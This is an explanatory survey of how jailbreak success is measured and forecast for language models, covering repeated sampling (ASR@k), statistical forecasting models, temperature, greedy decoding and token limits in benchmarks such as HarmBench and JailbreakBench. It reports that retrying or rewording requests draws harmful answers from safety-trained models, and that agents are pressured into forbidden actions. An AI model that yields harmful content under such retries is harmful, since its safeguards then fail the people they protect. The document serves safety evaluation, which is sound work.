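*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* plotted the negative logarithm of ASR@k against k on logarithmic axes. For most models, the points lay roughly on a straight line, which could be extended to larger k. For any one prompt, however, the probability that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than such a line. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traced the slower decline to differences between prompts. As k grows, the prompts that still fail are increasingly those with tiny per-attempt success rates. The paper proved that the share of prompts still failing falls in proportion to k^(−α)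 if the density of per-attempt success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is. Llama 3 8B departed from the line because every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so it lacked the concentration of near-zero rates that slows the decline.

Fitting the line also raises statistical problems. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the points are not independent, because a tester computes them all from the same answers, and that some are noisier than others. At small k, the points may not yet follow the line they approach at larger k. Some of the resulting forecasts exceeded 100%.

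Modelling the rates themselves avoids these problems. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a Beta-Binomial model:

1. The tester makes M attempts at each request and counts the b successes.
2. The model assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). If α is below 1, many rates lie close to zero.
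3. For any α and β, the probability of b successes in M attempts is C(M, b) × B(b + α, M − b + β) ÷ B(α, β), where B is a standard function called the beta function. A computer finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Because this step treats b as a count subject to chance, it avoids the plug-in error.
4. The tester averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. For large k, the failing share is proportional to k^(−α).
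5. Since the tester already knows ASR@M, the forecast can start from there:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) × (M/k)^α

If 60% of a benchmark's requests have succeeded within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 72% with α = 0.16 and 94% with α = 0.81, both of which occur in the paper's fits. A larger α therefore means that the remaining requests succeed in fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues at one point describe the relationship the other way round, but their formula clearly contradicts that description.

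The forecast was tested on 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three jailbreak methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. Each request was attempted 10,000 times to get an accurate value for ASR@1000. A forecast was then made from 100 of those attempts per request, and this procedure was repeated five times. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate.

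The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Chen and colleagues had shown years earlier that the plug-in estimate is too low. Half of the twelve true values were also above 97%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too low. Where there was more room, the errors were still small, and the largest was a forecast of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, so the method tends to underestimate risk, which is the worse kind of error in a safety test.

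The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a target ASR. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that three of the combinations would reach 95% ASR after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Kazdan and colleagues had fitted the same kind of model in 2025 but allocated attempts differently. Their program gives each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. At large k, the difference between success rates of 0.001 and 0.01 matters a great deal, whereas the difference between 0.25 and 0.75 hardly matters because the request will succeed either way. Feng and colleagues spread their attempts evenly and asked how many each request needs. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, they estimated α most precisely with about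 ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Testers who can add requests should therefore often add them before adding more attempts per request.

Both forecasting models assume that attempts are independent and that each request has a fixed success rate. In Feng and colleagues' version, each attempt draws a new prompt from the attacker, a new answer from the target model and a new verdict from the judge. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks that adapt to earlier answers. Neither forecast is justified for those jailbreaks, and the true ASR@k could be well above the forecast value.

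### When some requests never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request a rate above zero, so its forecast approaches 100% as k grows. Some real requests may have a rate of exactly zero, for example because a filter blocks them before the model answers. Feng and colleagues propose an extension in which a share π of the requests can never succeed, so ASR@k levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate because a rate of zero and a very small rate can produce the same data.

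For example, Model A from the first section gives a harmful answer 40% of the time to 35 of 100 requests and never to the other 65. If a tester collects 100 answers per request and fits the Beta-Binomial model without the extension, the estimate of α is about 0.09. The forecast success rate within 10,000 attempts is then about 57%, but the true rate is still 35%.

Now suppose that the 65 resistant requests each have a rate of one in 10,000 instead of zero. There is a 52% chance that none of the 6,500 answers to them is harmful, so the tester could easily get the same data and make the same forecast, but the true figure is now 76%. Adding π doesn't solve the problem, because a fit that puts all 65 requests in the never-succeeding group is right in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

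Sampling more answers lowers the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If none of 100 answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit is about 3%. If none of 10,000 is harmful, it is about 0.03%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Olmo 3 7B, one of the models they tested, gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests, but more attempts might still produce harmful answers to some of them.

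Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure very small rates without extrapolating from larger ones. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more probable under the altered model than under the original, it counts as one thousandth of a success. The average of these weighted successes is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. With this method, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't apply it to a closed model. The estimate can also be zero even if the original model's rate isn't, when the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

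### Forecasting more queries instead of more attempts

Unlike a tester who studies one persistent attacker, a company that runs a chatbot wants to know whether any of its users' queries will draw out a harmful answer. Users send a very large number of different queries, usually once each. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this risk from a small sample of queries.

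If ten users each send a different one of the mixed set's ten prompts once, the expected ASR is 16.4%, but the probability that at least one user gets a harmful answer is 95.7%. Most of that risk comes from the strongest prompt. A forecast over more queries therefore depends on the highest per-query rates, unlike a forecast over more attempts, which depends on the lowest.

Jones and colleagues first measure each query's rate p and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From a sample of 1,000 queries, they can thus estimate the rate that only one query in 100,000 would reach.

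The tests used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with samples of 100 to 1,000 queries used to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of the experiments, the rate was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

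The probability that a model outputs one particular sentence is a poor measure of the probability of harm, because the model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checking them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest rate were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, or 17 percentage points. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer that a strong prompt probably exists, but the error is too large for comparing two models with similar safeguards.

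Rates of zero have little effect here because the line uses only the ten highest scores. They matter only if fewer than ten queries have produced any harmful answer. When that happened, Jones and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 500. With only ten points, one unusually strong or weak query can change the line's slope. The forecast also fails if future queries come from a different source than the sample, as would happen if attackers learned which prompts work and shared them.

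### Why repeating a greedy answer adds no attempts

Under greedy decoding, a prompt's rate is either 0 or 1, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k returns the same value for every k. A hundred repetitions of an unchanged prompt are one attempt copied a hundred times. Applying the temperature calculation from the previous section to the mixed set shows how much this hides:

| Decoding | ASR, one attempt | ASR@50 |
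|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 13.0% | 31.4% |
| Temperature 1 | 16.4% | 74.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 24.2% | 99.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the attacker's success rate by 3 percentage points on a single attempt and by 43 points over 50 attempts. The weak prompts contribute little to the single-attempt rate but largely determine the rate over many attempts, and the lower temperature cuts their per-attempt rate from 0.02 to about 0.0004. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in code generation, where one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A very high temperature can also turn answers into gibberish, which this two-token calculation leaves out.

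Researchers can easily repeat greedy answers by accident. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this error in their own comparison of two jailbreaks over 100 attempts per request. One jailbreak changed the prompt at random each time. The other always produced the same prompt for a given request, and the tested model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 answers to that prompt differed only through small variations in the computation. Nothing looked wrong on inspection because the model had generated every answer, but the stored-answer formula no longer described an attacker who tries 100 times. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for both jailbreaks and repeated all the experiments.

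Greedy decoding can be used with ASR@k if the prompt changes at random between attempts, as it did for the first jailbreak. ASR@k requires randomness somewhere, whether in the prompt, the model's answer or a defence that itself samples.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct answers to each request, dividing by the number drawn, and taking the median over the requests. A result near 1 means nearly every answer to a typical request is different, while 100 identical answers to a typical request would give 0.01. Their main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00 after the repair.

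They treat a low value as a warning rather than proof of an error, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same refusal every time. A model with a stock refusal could also score low under proper sampling, and its identical refusals would still be separate failed attempts.

A high number of distinct answers doesn't prove that the attempts were independent. In Larsen's repeated greedy runs, the wording of an answer often changed while its label stayed the same. A tester should therefore also check the temperature and the random seeds.

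## What repeated sampling has revealed

Two models with the same ASR when one answer is sampled per prompt can have very different ASRs when fifty are sampled, depending on how their per-query success rates vary between prompts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* contains the most detailed measurements of this difference, for which Beyer, Scholten, Schwinn and Günnemann generated more than five billion tokens.

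The team tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the first 100 prompts of HarmBench. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are ordinary chat models, while the other two have extra protection. A version of Llama 3 8B was trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. A "deeply aligned" version of Llama 2 7B was trained to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. The team sampled answers at temperature 0.7, without top-k or top-p, and counted an answer as a successful jailbreak if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.5.

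### Fifty answers instead of one

The figures below are for prompts that a published jailbreak method revised over 250 steps to make a compliant opening more likely. The last column applies the formula for success within k attempts to each model's ASR@1, as if every prompt had the same success rate per query.

| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@50 | ASR@50 with a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | almost 100% |
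| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | almost 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 52% | 87% |

The deeply aligned Llama 2 failed on 4% of prompts when it gave one answer to each, and on 52% when it gave 50 answers and a single harmful one counted as a failure. Some of these failures are probably mistakes by the judge, which has 50 chances per prompt to make one, but such mistakes would have to be very common to explain the increase.

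All four models still did better than a uniform rate would predict. Rounding can't explain the gap, because if the circuit-breaker model's 2% were really 1.5%, the formula would still give 53%, almost five times the observed figure. So the prompts must differ widely in how often they work. Some succeed often and account for most of the ASR@1, while others succeed so rarely that 50 attempts usually all fail.

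Dividing ASR@1 by ASR@50 roughly estimates how often a prompt works, provided it works at all. The result is about 47% for Llama 3.1, 23% for Gemma 3, 18% for the circuit-breaker model and 8% for the deeply aligned model. The two protected models have similar ASRs for a single answer, but the circuit-breaker model fails fairly often on a few prompts, while the deeply aligned model fails occasionally on half of the prompts.

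### Changes in the ranking

Gemma 3 looks safer than Llama 3.1 when testers collect one answer per prompt, but less safe when they collect 50. Researchers attribute the reversal to Gemma's rare but severely harmful answers.

Gemma's lead at one answer is more certain than its deficit at 50. If we treat the results as independent random samples of 100 prompts, the 17-point lead is about 2.7 standard errors, and the 8-point deficit is only about 1.5. The data show that Gemma loses its lead, but chance could explain why it ends up behind.

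The team also compared the models under five jailbreak methods. The method used for the table above gave somewhat different figures this time, but Gemma again started below Llama 3.1 and ended above it, rising from 25% to 73% while Llama 3.1 rose from 32% to 65%. The ranking did not reverse under any of the other four methods. One of those four, a variant that uses a judge's feedback while it searches for a prompt, shows most clearly that a single answer can hide a difference between models. Both models had an ASR@1 of 37%, but within 50 answers Gemma reached 84% and Llama 3.1 only 68%.

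Angell and colleagues found another reversal without using any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 answers per request, it had given harmful answers to more.

The ranking of jailbreak methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly altered the letters of a request, and the other used a language model trained to write jailbreak text. The random alterations did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

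Beyer's team saw something similar when they changed the goal of their prompt search from a compliant opening to an unpredictable first token. On Llama 3.1, this lowered ASR@1 from 37% to 29% but raised ASR@50 from 79% to 84%, so a researcher who looked only at ASR@1 would have rejected the new goal.

Researchers can find harmful answers behind a refusal by calculation as well as by sampling. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a program that builds a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed length, has a judge label the end of each branch, and computes the probability of reaching a harmful end. This probability can distinguish models with identical attack success rates. The tests covered four models and 100 JailbreakBench requests.

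### Plain requests, asked many times

Repeated sampling can produce harmful answers even without a jailbreak. When Beyer's team sent Llama 3.1 8B the HarmBench requests unchanged, it gave a harmful answer to 46% of them within 50 attempts and to 65% within 1,000. The optimised prompts had reached 79% within 50, so a good jailbreak still greatly reduced the number of attempts an attacker needed.

A further experiment with unchanged requests compared two temperatures:

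| Model | One answer, temperature 0.7 | One answer, temperature 1.0 | 1,000 answers, temperature 0.7 | 1,000 answers, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 7% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 12% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Temperature made almost no difference to the jailbreak success rate with one answer per request. Over 1,000 answers, the higher temperature raised the rate by as much as 10 points, because it makes rare answers more likely. The deeply aligned model was an exception, failing on only 9% of the plain requests within 1,000 attempts at either temperature, although the optimised prompts had broken it 52% of the time within 50 attempts.

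The team then tried temperatures up to 2.0 on Llama 3.1. The ASR within 1,000 attempts was highest at a temperature near 1.0 and dropped sharply at higher temperatures, as the answers became incoherent.

The target's temperature matters less if the attacker changes the prompt between attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* changes the prompt randomly each time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smallest and largest drops among the text models tested.

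Angell and colleagues took repetition of unchanged requests furthest, with 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. These are the shares of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

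The two columns differ in both the decoding method and the number of answers. Switching from one greedy answer to one sampled answer usually changes the ASR by only a few points, so nearly all of the increase must come from the extra answers.

The studies show the same pattern but report different ASRs. Beyer's team recorded an ASR of 16% for a single greedy answer from Llama 3.1 8B to a plain request, while Angell and colleagues recorded 1.6%. The two teams used different request lists, and Angell and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it had a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.75. The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

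### Two or three clusters of answers

StrongREJECT's scores for the sampled answers formed two or three clusters between 0 and 1. Refusals scored below 0.1. Answers scoring between about 0.3 and 0.5 complied in form but were incomplete or irrelevant, and answers scoring above 0.5 were harmful.

An average score can therefore be misleading. A prompt that averages 0.3 may produce a useless answer every time, or it may produce refusals two-thirds of the time and a very harmful answer the rest of the time. An attacker gains from retrying only the second kind of prompt. The middle cluster of scores also lies just below the 0.5 threshold, so many useless answers would count as successes if the threshold were slightly lower.

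The clusters stayed in roughly the same places as the jailbreak methods revised their prompts. Revision mostly reduced the number of refusals. The proportion of harmful answers among non-refusals hardly changed, except in the deeply aligned model.

Most of the five methods did not consistently reduce refusals. When the team sampled 50 answers from the prompt at each step, only one method steadily improved its prompts on most models, and a second did so to a lesser extent. For the other three, the last prompt was usually about as good as the first.

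Some methods test an answer at every step of a search and report a success if any answer is harmful. Their attack success rate (ASR) rises as the search goes on, even if the prompts don't improve. The methods the team surveyed test between one and 10,000 answers per request, so a higher published ASR may only reflect more attempts.

### Unlearned models and a useful control

The same rise appears in models after unlearning. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When each answer scores 0 or 1, the calculation is the same as for ASR@k. They drew 200 answers per question from versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and a second model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The questions were about invented authors, so a model could have learned the facts only from the researchers' training data.

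The table gives the results at temperature 1 without a top-p limit. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are unlearning methods.

| Version of the model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods provide only an illusion of forgetting. The last row weakens that conclusion, because the retrained model never saw the facts and still reached 62.2% within 128 answers. It must have guessed correctly, or the checking model must have accepted wrong answers. BLUR-NPO and LoUK both ended below the retrained model, so their rise is not evidence that the facts survived. NPO ended at 74.5%, 12 points above the retrained model, which is better evidence of a real leak, though the leak is much smaller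 than the full 74.5%.

Here LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO with up to 64 answers but more with 128, although Reisizadeh and colleagues also report that the order of the methods almost always stays the same as k grows.

The experiment also shows that a top-p limit can cancel most of the effect of repeated sampling. With p = 0.2, leakage barely rose with the number of answers, even at temperature 1, whereas without a limit it rose clearly even at temperature 0.2. When p is this low, the most probable token is often the only one left to draw, so repeated samples come close to repeating the greedy answer.

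### Are many attempts a realistic standard?

Hardly any user sends the same request 50 times, and a provider monitoring its traffic could notice one who did. On this view, ASR@1000 models a very rare kind of attacker. Monteuuis and colleagues prefer the opposite standard, all-of-k consistency, which counts a prompt as a success only if it works on every attempt.

Attackers can sample repeatedly without much difficulty. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. For an attacker who runs an open model, sampling takes little computation compared with finding a good prompt. Beyer's team calculated that one step of the method behind their main results takes as much computation as 92 answers of 256 tokens. At that rate, 250 steps take as much as 23,000 answers, and sampling another 50 adds 0.2%. No provider monitors the attempts either,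 so a large k is a fair test for open models.

For a hosted model, the answer depends on how well the provider monitors repeated requests, which these studies did not test. The Best-of-N researchers sent up to 10,000 attempts per request to commercial models, but this is weak evidence of how a provider would treat an anonymous customer. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which also gave the project computing credits, and the team turned off Gemini's optional safety filter.

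The usual reply to the objection is that a popular model receives far more queries than any one attacker could send. Jones and colleagues put the number at billions a day. In an example from Angell and colleagues, each of a million daily queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. That makes one harmful answer a day on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one on a given day.

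Most queries to a real service are harmless, so it makes more sense to count only the harmful requests. Suppose a service receives a billion queries a day and one in 100,000 asks for something harmful. If those requests succeed 0.1% of the time on average, the service gives ten harmful answers a day to people who ask once. A benchmark of 500 such requests with one answer each would have about a 61% chance of recording no successes.

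This is a strong argument for sampling many answers, but it does not support using ASR@50 to measure everyday harm. The expected number of harmful answers is the number of harmful requests multiplied by their average per-query rate. Two models with the same average rate will give the same expected number of harmful answers to users who ask once, even if one has an ASR@50 of 11% and the other 52%. Extra samples make the estimate of a low average rate more precise.

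ASR@k is relevant to ordinary traffic when many people want the same dangerous information and one good answer is enough to do serious damage. Fifty users who each send the same prompt once have the same combined chance of getting that answer as one user who sends it 50 times. A limit on repeated requests from one account would not stop the fifty users.

People word the same request differently, and small changes in wording can matter more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to create jailbreaks. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated success rate per query was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. At those rates, a user would need more than five million attempts with the original for an even chance of success, but three attempts with the rewording would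 give a 63% chance.

A persistent user can also learn from each refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that used software tools on a user's behalf. A simulated attacker tried to get each agent to break its rules over a long conversation, and succeeded 1.6 to 4 times as often when it could read the agent's replies before writing its next message. For GPT-4o, the share of conversations ending in a forbidden action rose from 11% to 22%.

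Few people will send an identical prompt 1,000 times to a hosted model. But someone who rewords a request a few times, or adapts it in response to refusals, may be more likely to succeed than a low ASR@k for one fixed prompt suggests.

### Larger and newer models

The models in the main experiments are small, and most are at least a year old. Beyer's team tried two jailbreak methods on the larger Llama 3.1 70B and again found that extra sampling did much better than one greedy answer. No research paper appears to measure success within 50 or more attempts at a chat jailbreak on a frontier model from 2026, although developers may have published such figures in their own safety reports.

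The nearest results are from Asif and colleagues, who repeated their agent tests up to five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of the test cases in a single run and 8% at least once in five runs. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 42%. If each model had been equally likely to fail every case, the five-run figures would have been 14% and 73%, so failures were again concentrated in some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly safer than GPT-4o, but the share of cases it failed more than doubled within five runs.

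For plain harmful requests, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports an average ASR of 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna over three runs. This average does not determine what share of requests would succeed at least once for a user who tries each one 50 times (ASR@50). If GPT-6-Luna always complies with 2.7% of the requests and never with the rest, its ASR@50 is also 2.7%. If every request has a 2.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, its ASR@50 is about 75%.

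## How a token limit changes the result

After choosing a decoding method and a number of attempts, testers have to set a maximum length for each answer. A short limit saves computation and still catches most refusals, because a model that is going to refuse usually does so in its first sentence. But it can cut off relevant text, since some answers change course later and many take a while to reach anything dangerous.

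A token limit cuts off the model's answer without changing the text before the cut. The model normally has no information about the limit, so an answer cut at 50 tokens is the first 50 tokens of the longer answer it would have given. The judge then scores only that part, and whether the missing text raises or lowers the ASR depends on how the judge defines success.

### The same hundred answers at three lengths

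Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests in four ways:

| Number of answers | Course of the answer |
|---|---|
| 60 | Refuses in the first sentence and ends by token 40 |
| 15 | Agrees, withdraws at about token 80 and ends by token 120 |
| 10 | Refuses in the first sentence, then gives harmful detail from token 200 |
| 15 | Agrees and gives harmful detail after token 120 |

The true number of successes is 25, counting the ten answers that refuse and then comply and the fifteen that comply throughout. One tester uses phrase matching, and another uses a content judge, which counts a success as soon as harmful detail begins. The content judge makes mistakes only because of text that the limit cuts off.

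| Judge | First 50 tokens | First 150 tokens | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Judge of content | 0 | 15 | 25 |

At a limit of 50 tokens, the 15 comply-then-refuse answers don't yet contain a refusal, so phrase matching counts them as successes along with the 15 that comply throughout. The content judge counts no successes because no answer has reached its harmful part. One tester therefore reports an ASR of 30% and the other reports 0% for the same model and requests.

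The 30% is closer to the true 25% than any other wrong figure in the table, but only because its errors happen to partly cancel. It counts 15 real successes and 15 false ones, and misses ten real ones. Letting the answers finish removes the false successes but not the omissions, so the measured rate falls to 15%, which is further from the truth, even though the number of wrong verdicts drops from 25 to 10.

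At 150 tokens, the two judges agree on every answer, but both miss the ten refuse-then-comply answers. So agreement between judges is not evidence that the limit is long enough.

For a fixed set of answers, a longer limit can only lower the ASR under phrase matching, because extra text can add a refusal phrase but can't remove one. The excess at a given limit is the share of answers whose first refusal phrase comes after it. For a content judge, a longer limit can only raise the ASR, as long as a later withdrawal doesn't cancel harm already done:

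measured ASR = ASR on full answers × share of harmful answers that become harmful before the limit

In the example, that share is 0 at 50 tokens and 15/25, or 60%, at 150.

The share of harmful answers that become harmful before the limit also depends on how a model writes, which can distort comparisons. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 25% of requests. One answers directly, and 90% of its harmful answers become harmful within 150 tokens. The other begins with background and caveats, and only 40% of its harmful answers do. With a limit of 150 tokens, their measured ASRs are 22.5% and 10%. A new version of a model could show the same drop in ASR because it is wordier, even if it is equally vulnerable.

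More attempts make up for some of the loss. In the mixed set of ten prompts from the earlier sections, suppose the limit hides the harmful part of half of each prompt's harmful answers. The measured ASR for one answer falls by half, from 16.4% to 8.2%, but ASR@50 falls by less than a quarter, from 74.5% to 57.6%, because the stronger prompts still succeed at least once. More attempts don't help if a prompt's harmful detail always comes after the limit.

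### HarmBench's length experiment

While building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens the tested model generated could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. They calculated this rate for published jailbreak methods by phrase matching, as in earlier papers. Those papers did not use a standard generation length, and the HarmBench team concluded that comparisons between them were "effectively meaningless".

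The 30% figure applies only to phrase matching. The argument above implies that, with the same jailbreak prompts, shorter token limits produce higher measured success rates, so a paper that stopped generation early would have made the same jailbreak look stronger.

A short token limit probably distorts the results for some jailbreak methods more than others. One widely used kind searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. If only the beginning of the answer is scored, the test measures almost exactly what the search was optimising. Some of those answers may turn into refusals a few sentences later, which a short limit hides. A method that changes the subject or tone of the whole conversation doesn't get this advantage.

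HarmBench describes its trained classifier as more robust to changes in length. HarmBench sets the limit at 512 tokens to let the classifier's results converge, so that more text should hardly change the attack success rate.

The classifier still needs a fair amount of text. For a request to write malicious code, HarmBench's rules require actual code, not just comments or instructions. An answer that opens with a few hundred tokens explaining the approach before any code would count as a failure under a short limit and a success under a long one.

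### The defaults of two benchmarks

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the same year as HarmBench but set a much shorter default limit of 150 tokens. It also fixed the temperature at zero so that others could reproduce the results.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 510 | 100 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Default token limit | 512 | 150 |
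| Judge | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| ASR of one jailbreak method on Llama 2 7B | 31.8% | 3% |

The last row gives results for the same published method on the same model. The token limit can't account for all of the tenfold difference, since the requests and the judges also differ. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures for this method mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. They don't mention the 150-token limit in that explanation, although it would also lower the ASR with a content judge. Running their stored prompts again with a longer limit would show how much the limit contributes.

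An example record in their paper suggests that answers often reached the limit. In that run, 30 queries produced 3,729 tokens of answers, an average of 124 per answer. If the answers that finished on their own averaged 50 tokens, about three-quarters of the 30 must have reached the limit. This is only one run, with a model that rarely refuses, but a content judge needs the missing text in runs like this.

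JailbreakBench at least avoids the opposite error, overcounting successes, because it rejected phrase matching as a judge. In its comparison of judges, phrase matching wrongly counted 64.2% of the harmless examples as successes. With a 150-token limit, phrase matching would also have counted every answer in which the model began to comply and refused only after the 150th token.

### Is 512 tokens still enough?

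A limit of 512 tokens allows about 380 English words, at the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token. That is enough for a short set of instructions, but not for a long program or a detailed plan with an introduction and a list of materials.

HarmBench's token limit suited its own classifier and the models available in early 2024, many of them small open models. It may not suit models from 2025 and 2026, which can write much longer answers, and it doesn't suit every judge. A classifier that counts a clear attempt as a success can label an answer from its opening, whereas a rubric that rates how specific and convincing the answer is may give a higher score when it includes the later details. If success requires a minimum rubric score, the same truncated answer can succeed under the classifier and fail under the rubric.

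Testers can measure how the limit affects their own model's jailbreak success rate by generating each answer only once. They set a limit of at least 1,024 tokens, then have the judge score the first 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens of each answer. This gives the same results as separate runs with those limits, because the limit doesn't affect the tokens before it.

The resulting curve can go flat and then rise again, so a flat stretch isn't enough reason to stop raising the limit. In the example of 100 answers, the content judge's count reaches 15 shortly after token 120 and stays there until token 200. A tester who compared limits of 130 and 190 would conclude that the result had converged, and would miss ten of the 25 successes. Checking how many answers have reached the end-of-turn token is safer, because only those answers can no longer change.

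If some answers remain unfinished, a content judge can still provide a range. Let h be the number of answers already judged harmful, u the number that the limit cut off before any harm appeared, and n the total:

h/n ≤ ASR on full answers ≤ (h + u)/n

At 150 tokens in the example, h is 15 and u is 10, so the true ASR lies between 15% and 25%. At 50 tokens, h is 0 and u is 40, so the range is 0% to 40%. A wide range means the limit, rather than the model, determines much of the result.

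Leaving out the unfinished answers biases the ASR downward, because refusals tend to be short and are therefore overrepresented among the finished answers. In the example, only the 60 refusals are finished at 50 tokens, so an ASR calculated from finished answers would be zero.

### Cutting the text after the model has written it

A generation limit stops the model after a set number of tokens, while a judge limit shortens only what the judge reads. For the same number of tokens, both have the same effect on the ASR. A tester who has stored the full answers can correct a judge limit years later by scoring them again, but correcting a generation limit requires rerunning the experiment on the same version of the model, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn it.

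The tested model's output limit can also exceed the classifier's input limit without anyone noticing. The HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2, which can process 4,096 tokens at a time, including the instructions and the request. If the tested model writes 6,000 tokens, the judging software must drop part of the answer or fail. Reporting only the model's 8,000-token limit would then be accurate but misleading, because the classifier could not have judged the whole answer.

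A longer token limit can give the judge the whole text, but the judge can still misclassify some answers. Older judges often failed to recognise harmful content that followed an opening refusal.

### Judging an answer by its opening

Researchers still use very short limits. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied which training examples change how often Llama 3.2 3B refuses. To compare retrained versions of the model, they cut each answer to its first 30 tokens, a little over 20 words. They told the language model judge that the answers were cut and asked whether each was more likely to be a refusal or compliance.

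The same instructions count an answer as compliant if the model first refuses but later overrides its refusal. A judge that sees only 30 tokens can rarely observe this change, so it has to guess. On the 100 example answers, a judge that always guessed from the opening would report 30 successes, the same as phrase matching at 50 tokens, and for the same reasons. Using a capable language model as the judge doesn't help when the text that would settle the question is missing.

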